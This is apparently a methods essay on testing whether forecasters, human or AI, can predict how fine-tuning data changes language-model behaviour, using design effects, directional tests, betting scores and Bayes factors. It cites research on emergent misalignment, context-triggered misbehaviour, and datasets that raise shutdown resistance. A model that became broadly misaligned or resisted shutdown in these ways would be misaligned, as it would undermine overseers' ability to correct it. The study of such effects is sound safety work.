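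A later test on 540 datasets and 18 behaviours supports this reading. When three AI forecasters failed to name the target, 28% of their answers named another behaviour that the dataset induced, compared with 17% expected by chance. When the two most common behaviours earned no credit, the figure was 9%, below the 12% expected by chance. Ye and colleagues now recommend scoring forecasts by whether they identify the target.

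Scoring only the target is also a fairer test because the study has eight datasets for each behaviour, so always giving the same answer scores exactly 12.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, about 45 points above chance, and the standard error is about 6 points even if its three predictions for each dataset count as one.

The exact figure of 57% is less informative about how the model would do on other datasets, because Ye and colleagues chose the 64 partly by how well AI forecasters had already done on them. Three GPT-5.6 models, including Sol at a lower effort setting, had each tried to identify every dataset's target. For each behaviour, the study includes two datasets that none of the three models got right, and two each that one, two and all three got right. This selection fixed the three models' average accuracy at 50%, and their individual scores were 44%, 45% and 61%.

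### Researchers and datasets overlap

The 168 human predictions are related because each shares a researcher with seven others and a dataset with about 1.7 others on average. A researcher who understands fine-tuning well will tend to be right on all eight of their datasets, and everyone who reads a misleading dataset will tend to be wrong about it.

Ye and colleagues calculated intervals by resampling the datasets, which accounts for the second kind of dependence but not the first. When only the target counted, their margin over chance was 8 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 15. That interval is only slightly wider than 168 independent predictions would give, so sharing a dataset seems to have mattered little.

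Differences between researchers could matter more, because each made so many predictions. Suppose that two predictions by the same researcher have a correlation of 0.1, and two predictions about the same dataset have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is then approximately

1 + 7 × 0.1 + 1.7 × 0.2 = 2.0

and the 168 predictions are worth about 82 independent ones. The interval for the margin would run from about −0.5 to 17 points, which just includes zero. These correlations are assumptions. Multi-way clustering could replace them with estimates from the individual answers, though 21 researchers are few enough for the error to come out somewhat too small.

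The study therefore provides only weak evidence that researchers can predict these effects at all. The evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol predicts them better than researchers do is much stronger, because the difference is 36 points when only the target counts. Both results apply to new datasets for the same eight behaviours. A claim about new behaviours would have a sample of eight groups.

### Testing the same dataset on more models

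Researchers can enlarge a study like this by training more models on the same datasets. Ye and colleagues did so with two Llama models and three larger Qwen models, and 72% of the datasets in the full collection raised the target behaviour in all five models. The share varied by behaviour, from 55% for encouraging drunk driving to 85% for speaking as if from the nineteenth century.

The extra models would add little to a test of someone who forecasts by reading the data. If the forecaster names the wrong behaviour, the prediction is wrong for every model. If the forecaster names the right one, it is usually right for every model. Suppose that the forecaster identifies the target for 57% of datasets, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that each model shows the effect 90% of the time. Even if the exceptions are independent from one model to the next, the hits on two models have a correlation of

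(0.57 × 0.9² − 0.513²) / (0.513 × 0.487) ≈ 0.80

where 0.513 is the overall hit rate, 0.57 × 0.9. Five models are then worth 1.2 independent tests. A study with 64 datasets and five models would have 320 results, but its hit rate would be about as precise as one from 76 independent predictions. Testing 12 more datasets on a single model would achieve nearly the same precision as adding four models for all 64.

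Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave three leading AI models the results of training weaker models on the same dataset. The leading models' AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model's results, and adding results from more than about seven made the forecasts slightly worse.

The 72% warrants caution because Ye and colleagues counted an effect if the behaviour exceeded the model's own rate before training. They later found that ordinary training data can also raise some behaviours above that threshold, so some of the agreement between models may come from fine-tuning in general and not from the particular dataset. The results would then be even less independent, because different datasets would share the same cause. In a revised collection, DSSE-1.1, Ye and colleagues also require the effect to exceed what 40 models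 trained on random samples of ordinary data showed.

The agreement is also weaker for datasets whose effects are hardest to forecast. Of the datasets whose target all three GPT-5.6 models had failed to identify, 53% affected all five additional models, compared with 84% of those whose target they had identified. Extra models are therefore more informative for surprising datasets. Some of the disagreement is probably training noise, since when Ye and colleagues trained the same model again on the 540 datasets in the later test, 25% of the datasets did not raise their target behaviour above the untrained rate.

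In both studies, the dataset appears to be the main source of dependence among forecasts based on reading the data. The model matters more for other claims, since Domingues and colleagues' thirteen datasets affected some models far more than others. A forecaster who claims to know which models will be little affected by a dataset has to be tested on many models, and the results should be grouped by model.

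### Eight datasets and one direction

The number of distinct datasets limits the number of independent tests much more in *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method averages a model's internal activations over a dataset and adds this average to the activations while the model answers test questions. It uses the change in the model's answers to forecast what training would do. The paper tests this method on eight datasets with the model Qwen3-14B. Four are subliminal-learning datasets, each carrying a hidden preference for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. The other four contain ordinary instructions or computer code, and are used to test whether the method can forecast if training on them would make the model less safe.

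| Dataset | Rate before training | Forecast | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Instructions with safety topics | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Instructions without safety topics | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Secure code | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
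| Insecure code | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |

The method forecast a rise every time and was right for seven of the eight results, so it did no better than always guessing "up". The last four results also share a base model, a set of attack prompts and a single measurement of the rate before training, so they may amount to little more than one test.

Wang and colleagues also chose the strength of the intervention in a way that favours forecasts of a rise. For each forecast, they tried a range of strengths and took the largest effect that left the model's answers coherent. For the instructions with safety topics, the rate of unsafe answers rose to 47.3% when they added the average and to 48.0% when they subtracted it. The forecast of a rise for that dataset may therefore reflect disruption to the model more than anything in the data.

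Better evidence comes from comparing the four preference datasets with similar datasets that had no hidden preference. The method forecast a rise for each preference dataset and no change for its counterpart. The results matched these forecasts for pandas, Reagan and the UK, but the preference for New York collapsed after training on either dataset in its pair. If we randomly shuffle the forecasts within each pair, the chance of doing this well is 1 in 8. Wang and colleagues also tested two other models, but only on the panda and New York datasets, so those tests add no new datasets.

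## What changes when calls are made one after another?

Twelve fine-tunes rarely finish training at the same time. A forecaster who sees each result before making the next call can easily get a long run of correct calls by predicting the same direction as the last result.

Suppose the first of twelve fine-tunes is equally likely to go up or down, and each later one goes the same way as the one before it with probability 0.9. A forecaster who knows nothing about training can flip a coin for the first call and then predict the last result each time. The expected number of correct calls is 0.5 + 11 × 0.9 = 10.4. The chance of getting all twelve right is 0.5 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.16, and the chance of getting at least ten right is 0.80.

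Correcting for clustering does not help in this example. Whether one fine-tune matches its predecessor does not affect whether the next one does, so the copier's hits are independent and the design effect is 1. The coin-flip calculation is wrong because it uses a 0.5 chance of a hit for every call, when the chance is 0.9 on eleven of them.

The shuffled-call test also goes wrong, because it assumes that the calls do not depend on the outcomes. Suppose six fine-tunes go up and then six go down. A copier that repeats the previous outcome and gets its first call right misses only the seventh, which gives eleven hits from seven "up" calls and five "down" calls. Only 6 of the 792 ways to arrange those calls do as well, so the p-value is 0.008.

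### Scoring the departures

The persistence baseline is the score from predicting that each result will match the last one on a related model. Sitthiyot and Holasut list persistence with random guessing as a benchmark that takes no skill. After the first call, which has no predecessor, every call either agrees with persistence or departs from it. When it agrees, the forecaster and the baseline are both right or both wrong. When it departs, exactly one of them is right. So over all calls after the first,

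forecaster's hits − baseline's hits = correct departures − wrong departures

Only departures from persistence can distinguish a skilled forecaster from someone who always repeats the last direction. If all twelve fine-tunes go up and the forecaster says "up" every time, there are no departures to score. If five go up, the next four go down and the last three go up, a forecaster who gets all twelve right has departed from persistence twice and been right both times. Someone who chose when to depart without insight would have a 0.1 chance of being right each time, and a 0.01 chance of being right both times.

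A forecaster can know something about when the direction will change and still do worse than a copier. Suppose that over a longer record a forecaster departs from copying ten times and is right on four. If each departure had a 0.1 chance of being right, four or more would be right only 1.3% of the time, so the forecaster probably knows something. But copying would have been right on the other six, for two more hits. To beat the baseline, a forecaster has to be right on more than half of the departures.

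The baseline depends on the order of the fine-tunes. A researcher who trains on four medical datasets and then four coding datasets will probably see more matches than one who alternates between them. The baseline also depends on which earlier model counts as related. Chen and colleagues' majority-vote baseline, for example, uses weaker models trained on the same dataset.

*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that an easier benchmark can make skill harder to demonstrate. The paper studies the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the average errors of two forecasts. A naive benchmark tends to be wrong for long stretches, and this dependence makes the test less able to detect that the other forecast is better. The test found no significant difference between a simple statistical model of euro-area inflation and a constant forecast of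 2%, even at short horizons where the constant forecast was less accurate. With still stronger dependence, the test starts to indicate differences that do not exist.

If neighbouring fine-tunes move in the same direction 90% of the time, someone who always says "up" will be wrong in long runs, with a correlation of 0.8 between one miss and the next. The persistence baseline, which repeats the previous direction, misses only when the direction changes. In this example, it is harder to beat because it is right 90% of the time, and easier to test against because its misses are independent.

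### Directional tests from economics

Economists have long tested forecasts of whether growth, inflation or share prices will rise. Pesaran and Timmermann proposed one of the standard tests in 1992. It compares the hit rate P̂ with P*, the hit rate expected if the calls had nothing to do with the outcomes. If x̄ is the share of calls that are "up" and ȳ is the share of outcomes that are, then

P* = x̄ȳ + (1 − x̄)(1 − ȳ)

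PT = (P̂ − P*) / √(V(P̂) − V(P*))

V is the estimated variance. When the number of calls T is large, the statistic is close to √T · r, where r is the correlation between calls and outcomes. For such T, it follows a standard normal distribution if there is no skill. The statistic is undefined if all calls or all outcomes are in the same direction, so it can't be calculated for twelve "up" calls. For the copier with eleven hits, it is 3.1, which would normally be strong evidence of skill.

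The test assumes that, without skill, each outcome is independent of the ones before it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2009), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multicategory Variables*, extended it to outcomes that are not. For ups and downs, the idea is to regress the outcome on the call and on what happened the time before:

y_t = a + b·x_t + c·y_(t−1) + d·x_(t−1) + error

Here x_t is 1 for an "up" call and y_t is 1 for an "up" outcome. If b is zero, the call adds no predictive information beyond the previous outcome and the previous call. If dependence lasts longer than one step, the regression needs more lags. For a forecaster who always repeats the previous outcome, x_t and y_(t−1) are always equal, so the regression cannot separate them and there is no remaining skill to measure.

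In the 2006 working-paper version, Pesaran and Timmermann simulated calls that had no relation to the outcomes and tested them at the 5% level. The simulated directions matched the previous one about 50%, 67% or 80% of the time. These are the false positive rates:

| Number of calls | Plain test, 50% match | Plain test, 67% match | Plain test, 80% match | Test with lags, 80% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
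| 20 | 4.2% | 7.2% | 15.3% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 6.8% | 10.3% | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 9.7% | 24.6% | 5.6% |

When calls and outcomes both come in runs, the plain test gives too many false positives even in a long record, because the runs sometimes line up by chance and produce many hits at once. If each call and each outcome matches the one before it 90% of the time, the variance of the hit count is multiplied by 1 + 2(0.64 + 0.64² + …), or about 4.6, and the false positive rate in a long record is about 36%.

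These false positives are a different problem from copying. The simulated calls contained no information about the outcomes, whereas a copier's calls do predict them. A plain test is therefore correct when it finds a relationship in the copier's record, but the copier needs no knowledge of training to produce it. The version with lags deals with both problems because it measures what a call adds to the last result.

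Pesaran and Timmermann examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters' predictions of US economic growth from 1992 to 2005. Without a correction for serial correlation, the test gave strong evidence that the forecasters could predict which range growth would fall into in the current year. With the correction, that evidence remained only when growth was divided into four ranges, not two or three.

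Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014), in *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, found that Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test, like the plain Pesaran–Timmermann test, are "markedly oversized" with serial correlation, meaning that they give too many false positives. They review tests that allow for serial correlation and propose a bootstrap. A bootstrap can preserve runs by resampling blocks of consecutive calls with their outcomes, as long as dependence fades within a block. Twelve calls in blocks of three leave only four blocks, which brings back the problem of few clusters.

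Twelve calls are also too few for the regression. Even with 20 calls and directions that matched 80% of the time, the version with lags detected a strong relationship between calls and outcomes 52% of the time.

### Testing by betting

Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, proposes testing a probability forecast by betting against it, which avoids estimating the dependence from the record. The sceptic starts with $1 and, before each outcome, buys a bet at the price the forecast implies is fair, never risking more than their current balance. If the $1 grows to $1,000, either the forecast was wrong or the sceptic was very lucky.

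To apply this to direction calls, let the tested forecast be a rule that needs no insight, such as "each result matches the last with probability 0.9". Let p_t be the probability that the rule gave to the direction that occurred, and q_t the probability that the forecaster gave to it. Betting according to the forecaster's probabilities multiplies the money by q_t/p_t each time, so the final amount is

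S = (q₁/p₁) × (q₂/p₂) × … × (q₁₂/p₁₂)

S is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the forecaster made the results than the rule did. If the rule is right, each factor has an expected value of 1, whatever happened before. This is because weighting each possible factor by the rule's probability for it cancels the p's and leaves the forecaster's own probabilities, which sum to 1. The outcomes do not have to be independent, because each p_t already takes the past into account. If the rule is right, the chance that S ever reaches K is therefore at most 1/K.

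Suppose a forecaster gives 99% to each call, and all twelve fine-tunes go up. Against a fair coin, each hit multiplies the score by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and the final score is about 3,600. Against persistence, the first hit still multiplies the score by 1.98, but each of the other eleven multiplies it by only 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, and the final score is about 5.6. Shafer suggests that a score of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

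The score rises quickly if the forecaster correctly calls a change of direction, because persistence gave that result a probability of only 0.1:

| Record, with 99% on every call | Score against a fair coin | Score against persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve hits, no change of direction | 3,600 | 5.6 |
| Twelve hits, one change of direction | 3,600 | 51 |
| Twelve hits, two changes of direction | 3,600 | 460 |
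| Eleven hits, one change missed | 37 | 0.5 |

The last row shows the result for a copier who claims 99% confidence when the direction changes once after a correct first call. The record looks good compared with a coin flip, but against the persistence rule the sceptic has lost half the money. A copier who honestly gives 90% to each match has the same probabilities as the persistence rule, and so neither wins nor loses against it.

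A betting score is also valid whenever the forecaster decides to stop, whereas an ordinary p-value assumes that the number of calls was fixed in advance. Someone who makes twelve calls by flipping a coin has a 1.9% chance of a final p-value below 0.05, but a 6.3% chance of seeing one at some point if they check after every call. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) argues more generally that a valid p-value for an improvised search requires a complete plan, including what the researcher would have done after every other possible result. Betting requires only that the forecaster make each bet before seeing the outcome and risk no more than the money that remains.

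### Setting the chance too low

The weak point of the method is the probability p_t. If it is too low for the results that tend to occur, the expected factor is more than 1 and the sceptic makes money without insight. For the record of twelve rises, the score depends heavily on the assumed chance of a match:

| Assumed chance that a result matches the last | Score for twelve hits at 99%, no change of direction |
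|---|---|
| 50% | 3,600 |
| 70% | 90 |
| 80% | 21 |
| 90% | 5.6 |
| 95% | 3.1 |

Further calls make this error worse. Suppose fine-tunes really match 90% of the time, but the tested rule sets the rate at 70%. A forecaster who copies the previous direction and gives it 90% each time multiplies their score by 1.29 when the direction repeats and by one third when it changes. After 40 calls with 36 matches, the score is about 105. This shows that the 70% rate was wrong, but the forecaster knows nothing about individual fine-tunes.

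Assuming a very high persistence rate can raise the score, because each correctly called change of direction then counts for more. It is safer to calculate the score for every plausible rate and report the lowest. For twelve hits with two changes of direction, the score is at least 330 whatever the rate. With no changes, it can be as low as 1.8, nearly all of it from the first call.

Another option, which doesn't require a persistence rate, is to treat persistence as a rival forecaster and test which of the two is more accurate. Choe and Ramdas (2021) developed such tests in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* and used them to compare FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas bookmakers on baseball games. Coroneo and Iacone note that these tests need no assumptions about dependence but require a limit on how much one forecast can outscore the other. Direction calls meet that condition because the scores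 on any call differ by at most one hit.

### Calls registered together

If the forecaster registers all twelve calls before any result is known, copying within the set is impossible. The outcomes are still related, though. This table compares the copier with someone who says "up" twelve times in advance, using fine-tunes that match their predecessor 90% of the time:

| | Copies each last result | Registers twelve "up" calls in advance |
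|---|---|---|
| Expected hits | 10.4 | 6 |
| Chance of twelve hits | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Chance of ten or more | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Chance of no hits | Almost zero | 0.16 |
| Correlation between neighbouring hits | 0 | 0.8 |

A perfect record is equally likely in both cases, because both forecasters need the first result to go the right way and the next eleven to match it. The dependence between fine-tunes raises the copier's chance of each hit. The batch forecaster's chance stays at 1/2, but its calls tend to succeed or fail together, so the twelve count as only about two independent calls.

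The correct adjustment depends on whether the forecaster saw earlier results before making each call. If so, the record needs a baseline that uses those results. If the calls were made as a batch, the count needs a correction for correlated hits. The difference is clearest in records that are good but not perfect. Ten or eleven hits are typical for a forecaster who copies earlier results, but much less common for a batch forecaster without insight.

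Betting can be used on a batch if the tested rule gives a probability for the whole set of results. Under the persistence rule, twelve rises have a probability of 0.16 and the score is again 5.6. Under the earlier shared-cause model with ρ = 0.1, the score is about 18. If the calls come in several batches, such as one per base model, the batch scores can be multiplied. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) develops related tests for regression, in which evidence accumulates with each new cluster rather than each new observation.

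Registration also doesn't prevent a forecaster from copying results that were available before the batch began. Someone who has read Cao and colleagues' results for instruction datasets could register twelve "up" calls on similar fine-tunes and get them all right, with a timestamp showing that the calls were made before the outcomes were known. The persistence baseline for a batch should therefore use the most recent results on related models that the forecaster could have seen.

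## When do correct calls show that a forecaster understands training?

A forecaster who gets twelve calls right may understand how training data changes a model, or may know a single rule, "fine-tuning this model raises this behaviour", and have applied it twelve times. Ruling out guesswork does not show which explanation is right. To choose between them, we have to compare how probable the record is under each.

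### The Bayes factor

Suppose a forecaster who understands the data has a 0.9 probability of getting each call right, independently of the other calls. The probability of getting all twelve calls right is then 0.9¹², or about 0.28. A forecaster who relies on the rule is certain to get all twelve right if the rule is true of this model. If the rule has an even chance of being true, and gives the wrong call every time when it is false, this forecaster has a 0.5 probability of getting all twelve right.

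The Bayes factor is the ratio of two such probabilities:

B = P(record | understanding) / P(record | rule)

Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, explain that the Bayes factor, B, measures the evidence separately from anyone's prior opinion. Multiplying someone's prior odds by B gives the odds they should hold after seeing the evidence.

For the twelve hits, B is 0.56 if the rule had an even chance of being true and 0.28 if it was certain. The record therefore favours the rule over understanding, by a factor of 1.8 or 3.5. On the scale Kass and Raftery take from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a factor below 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention", and one between 3.2 and 10 is substantial. Someone who began with equal odds, and thought the rule had an even chance of being true, would end up 36% confident that the forecaster understands training. But the same record is about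 1,160 times as probable if the forecaster understands training as it is if they flipped coins.

We can also follow the Bayes factor one call at a time. The first hit has probability 0.9 under understanding and 0.5 under the rule, so the Bayes factor is 1.8 in favor of understanding. That hit also shows that the rule holds, which makes every later hit certain under the rule but only 90% likely under understanding. Each later hit therefore shifts the Bayes factor toward the rule, and it favors the rule from the seventh hit on.

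The figure of 0.9 is an assumption. When a hypothesis contains an unknown number, Kass and Raftery average over its plausible values instead of using the best-fitting one. If every accuracy from 50% to 100% is equally likely for a forecaster with understanding, twelve hits have probability 0.15, and the record favours the rule by a factor of about 3.3. Even if understanding guaranteed every hit, the record would favour it by only a factor of 2 over a rule with an even chance of being true.

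### One call on which the explanations disagree

Now add a thirteenth fine-tune. The forecaster expects the behaviour to fall, while the rule implies a rise, and the behaviour falls. If that result had probability 0.9 under understanding and 0.1 under the rule, this one call multiplies the odds by nine:

| How the rule works on the first twelve fine-tunes | Chance of twelve hits | B after twelve hits | B after the thirteenth |
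|---|---|---|---|
| It always holds | 1 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| It has an even chance of always holding | 0.5 | 0.56 | 5.1 |
| It holds with independent exceptions, one in ten | 0.28 | 1 | 9 |

In the last row, the first twelve calls don't change the odds, because both explanations make each hit equally probable. A thousand more such calls wouldn't change them either. The thirteenth call matters because it could have counted against the forecaster. If the behaviour had risen, the odds would have moved by a factor of nine towards the rule.

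A forecaster who can make only twelve calls should therefore make some of them on cases of disagreement. In the even-chance case, B is about 565 for nine ordinary calls and three calls on disagreements, all correct, compared with 0.56 for twelve correct ordinary calls. If one of the three disagreement calls is wrong, B is still 7. These figures assume that exceptions to the rule occur independently, so they do not hold if the three cases are versions of one unusual dataset.

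Noise in training weakens such a test. If one run in five gives the wrong direction by chance, a single result shifts the odds by a factor of 2.8 instead of nine. Taking the majority of three runs with independent errors raises this to 4.5. Such noise occurs in practice. When Ye and colleagues retrained a model on 540 of their datasets with surprising side effects, only 66% passed their strict test for the intended effect again. The failures were mostly datasets with weak effects. Repeated runs add little when counted as extra calls, but they are worth doing when so much depends on a single result.

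### Matched datasets

One way to find a disagreement is to change a single feature of a dataset and keep the rest. The best-known example is the original work on emergent misalignment, in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code that users had not asked for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes that study's two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security.

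Models trained on unrequested insecure code became broadly misaligned, while those trained on either control did not. One control also contained insecure code, but the user had requested it for teaching. A forecaster who relied on the rule "insecure code makes models misaligned" would have made the same call for both insecure datasets and got one wrong. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching version is harmless because the assistant's answers no longer imply bad intentions. A forecaster who already held that view could have called both results correctly.

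A null result is informative only if the training worked. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the teaching version write insecure code about as often as those trained on the original. The teaching-version models learned this narrow habit without becoming broadly misaligned, so failed training does not explain the difference.

In a later test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and put the usual questions inside a prompt about preparing class materials. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so on the plain questions. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. *Inoculation Prompting* similarly found that telling the model "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" brought back a little misalignment. A call of "no broad misalignment" would therefore be right on one set of questions and wrong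 on another, so the forecaster has to name the test in advance.

These results suggest a third theory, that the model learns to misbehave in settings that resemble its training data. Under this theory, misaligned answers should become more common on questions about teaching but not on plain questions, as happened with GPT-4.1. But GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the same classroom prompt. A forecaster would need to know something beyond these three theories to say beforehand which of the two models would show the effect.

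Changing the amount of bad data can also distinguish a forecaster who follows a rule from one who has a better theory. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On plain questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they asked for answers as a Python string, misalignment was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. The average rose with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. A forecaster who assumes that more bad data always means more bad behaviour would miss those reversals.

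### Separating two theories that usually agree

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models answer more harmfully when a prompt lies closer to the training data. Another explanation was that open-ended prompts might simply leave more room for a harmful answer. The three advice datasets could not separate these explanations, because their more open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the data. In the fourth dataset, insecure code, the more open-ended prompts did not tend to lie closer, and distance still predicted harmfulness, so open-endedness alone cannot explain the finding.

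Li and colleagues also tested the distance measure on prompts they had paraphrased or added random text to, and it no longer predicted how harmfulness would change. A direction in activation space, fitted separately to each training dataset, predicted the change better. The original tests did not reveal this weakness because none of them used altered prompts.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a model's weights before fine-tuning to forecast where training will move a particular score, and tests the forecast on both the insecure code and its teaching version. Across three fine-tuning seeds, the forecast and actual changes, averaged within clusters, correlated at 0.79 to 0.80 for insecure code, and the pattern was somewhat weaker for the teaching version. These correlations measure how well the forecast predicts which clusters move most within a dataset.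 A forecast could do this well for both datasets and still miss that only one makes the model misaligned on ordinary questions, so that difference needs a separate call. The relationship was also about as strong after 20 training steps as after 375, so measuring the same run at six checkpoints adds little to the test.

### Exceptions in existing collections

Researchers can take some test cases from existing datasets. In Ye and colleagues' collection, "up" is always the right call for a dataset's target behaviour, so the other behaviours are more useful for testing forecasters. Of the 540 datasets they retested, 71% raised resistance to shutdown, whatever they had been designed to do. If a forecaster gives 90% to each call about this behaviour, a correct "rise" multiplies the odds favouring the forecaster over a rule that assigns every dataset a 71% chance of a rise by only 1.3. A correct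 "no rise" multiplies those odds by 3.1, so datasets that don't raise resistance to shutdown are the more useful ones to look for.

The collection also records which datasets mislead a reader. For 20% of the datasets, all three AI models that read the data failed to pick the target from a list of eight. A forecaster who does well on these has gone beyond the obvious reading. But their accuracy on these datasets would be a poor guide to their accuracy on ordinary ones, because the selection favours hard cases.

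Chen and colleagues built six datasets of accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy and music theory, which they expected to have no effect, and ten datasets designed to cause a specific failure. Their scoring has only two outcomes, "rise" and "no rise", so a fall counts the same as no change. A record that includes reversals needs a third outcome, "fall", with its own threshold.

Asking forecasters to explain their calls is a poor substitute for these tests. Chen and colleagues trained an open model on its own written reasoning, keeping only the examples that had led to reasonably accurate forecasts. Its AUROC on new questions fell slightly, from 0.553 to 0.542. Training on the outcomes alone instead raised it to 0.682. Chen and colleagues suspect that much of the reasoning behind the good forecasts was poor, though they did not test this.

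### When a rule is good enough

A developer can reasonably decide what to train on without a deep theory. If fine-tuning a certain model on instruction data nearly always weakens its refusals, the developer can add safety examples or choose other data without knowing why. A simple rule is also easy to check and may be more reliable than a subtle theory.

Following a rule is also hard to distinguish from understanding, because part of understanding a rule is knowing where it stops working. One rule that fits Cao and colleagues' results is that fine-tuning on general instruction data raises harmful compliance by at least ten points, while fine-tuning on mathematics problems or medical exam questions does not. This rule is right for 126 of their 138 fine-tunes, or 91%, about the accuracy we assumed for a forecaster with understanding.

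But that rule comes from the same results it describes, and it is unclear where it stops holding. Extending it from mathematics to programming, on the assumption that technical data is safe, would have been wrong for two of Cao and colleagues' three runs on programming data. This hardly matters to a developer who keeps to familiar kinds of data, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to rely on the forecaster for a new kind. Only calls on data outside the rule's limits can show whether that reliance is wise.

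### Designing the record

The arrangement of the calls matters as much as their number. By the design effect formula, twelve calls with a correlation of 0.5 within each cluster are worth the following:

| Arrangement of twelve calls | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Twelve clusters of one | 12 |
| Six clusters of two | 8 |
| Four clusters of three | 6 |
| Two clusters of six | 3.4 |
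| One cluster of twelve | 1.8 |

Adding clusters takes a lot of work if each one needs another base model and another source of data. Mixing "up" and "down" calls within each cluster takes less work and removes most of the problem that correlation causes when testing whether a forecaster understands training. Matched datasets provide this mix because the forecaster expects one version to raise the behaviour and the other not to. A claim about base models in general still requires new base models, even when the calls are balanced.

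The forecaster should hold out whole families of datasets, so that no test dataset is closely related to one whose results the forecaster has already seen.

Researchers should also register the clusters before they see any results. Different groupings give different standard errors, and anyone who chooses afterwards will be tempted to pick the grouping with the smallest. They should also register the threshold for a rise, the test questions, the simple rule to beat, and the probability of each result under both the theory and the rule.

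Finally, they should publish the base model, data source and judge for every call, so that a reader who disagrees with the grouping can redo it. Medicine has a precedent in TRIPOD-Cluster, a 19-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models that use data from several hospitals, practices or earlier studies. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* explains each item with published examples and recommends submitting the completed checklist with the paper.

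### A model report

Suppose a forecaster believes that harmful answers in training data cause broad misalignment only when users did not ask for them. The forecaster pairs each of four base models with a different data source and trains it separately on three versions of the data: unrequested harmful answers, the same answers requested for teaching, and harmless answers. A rival rule predicts that harmful answers always cause a rise in broad misalignment. The rule and the forecaster's theory make different predictions only for the four teaching versions, and each assigns 90% probability to its predicted outcome on every call.

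All twelve calls are correct. The report gives two measures of the evidence because each compares the forecaster with a different rival. In the shuffle test, the rival knows that one of the two harmful versions will cause a rise but not which one, while in the Bayes factor, the rival expects both to cause a rise. The Bayes factor depends heavily on whether exceptions to the rule occur separately or together, so the report gives it for three values of ρ, using the beta-binomial model for the middle one.

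| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Registration | Calls, clusters, threshold and rival rule, all before training |
| Base models and data sources | Llama, insecure code; Qwen, bad medical advice; Gemma, poisonous recipes; Olmo, false trivia answers |
| Clusters | Four, each with one base model, one data source and three calls |
| Test and judge | The eight standard questions with no added prompt; one judge model for all calls |
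| Meaning of "rise" | At least 5 points above the base model in two of three runs |
| Calls | Four "rise", eight "no rise" |
| Hits | 12 of 12 |
| Hits from always answering "no rise" | 8 of 12 |
| Hits from the rival rule | 8 of 12 |
| Calls that differ from the rival rule | 4, all correct |
| Shuffling the two harmful versions within each cluster | p = 1/16, or 0.063 |
| Bayes factor against the rival rule | 6,600 at ρ = 0; 65 at ρ = 0.3; 9 at ρ = 1 |
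| Lower end of the 95% interval for the hit rate | 75% at ρ = 0; 67% at ρ = 0.3; 48% at ρ = 1 |
| Not tested | Questions that resemble the training data; other judges; the same data on a second base model |
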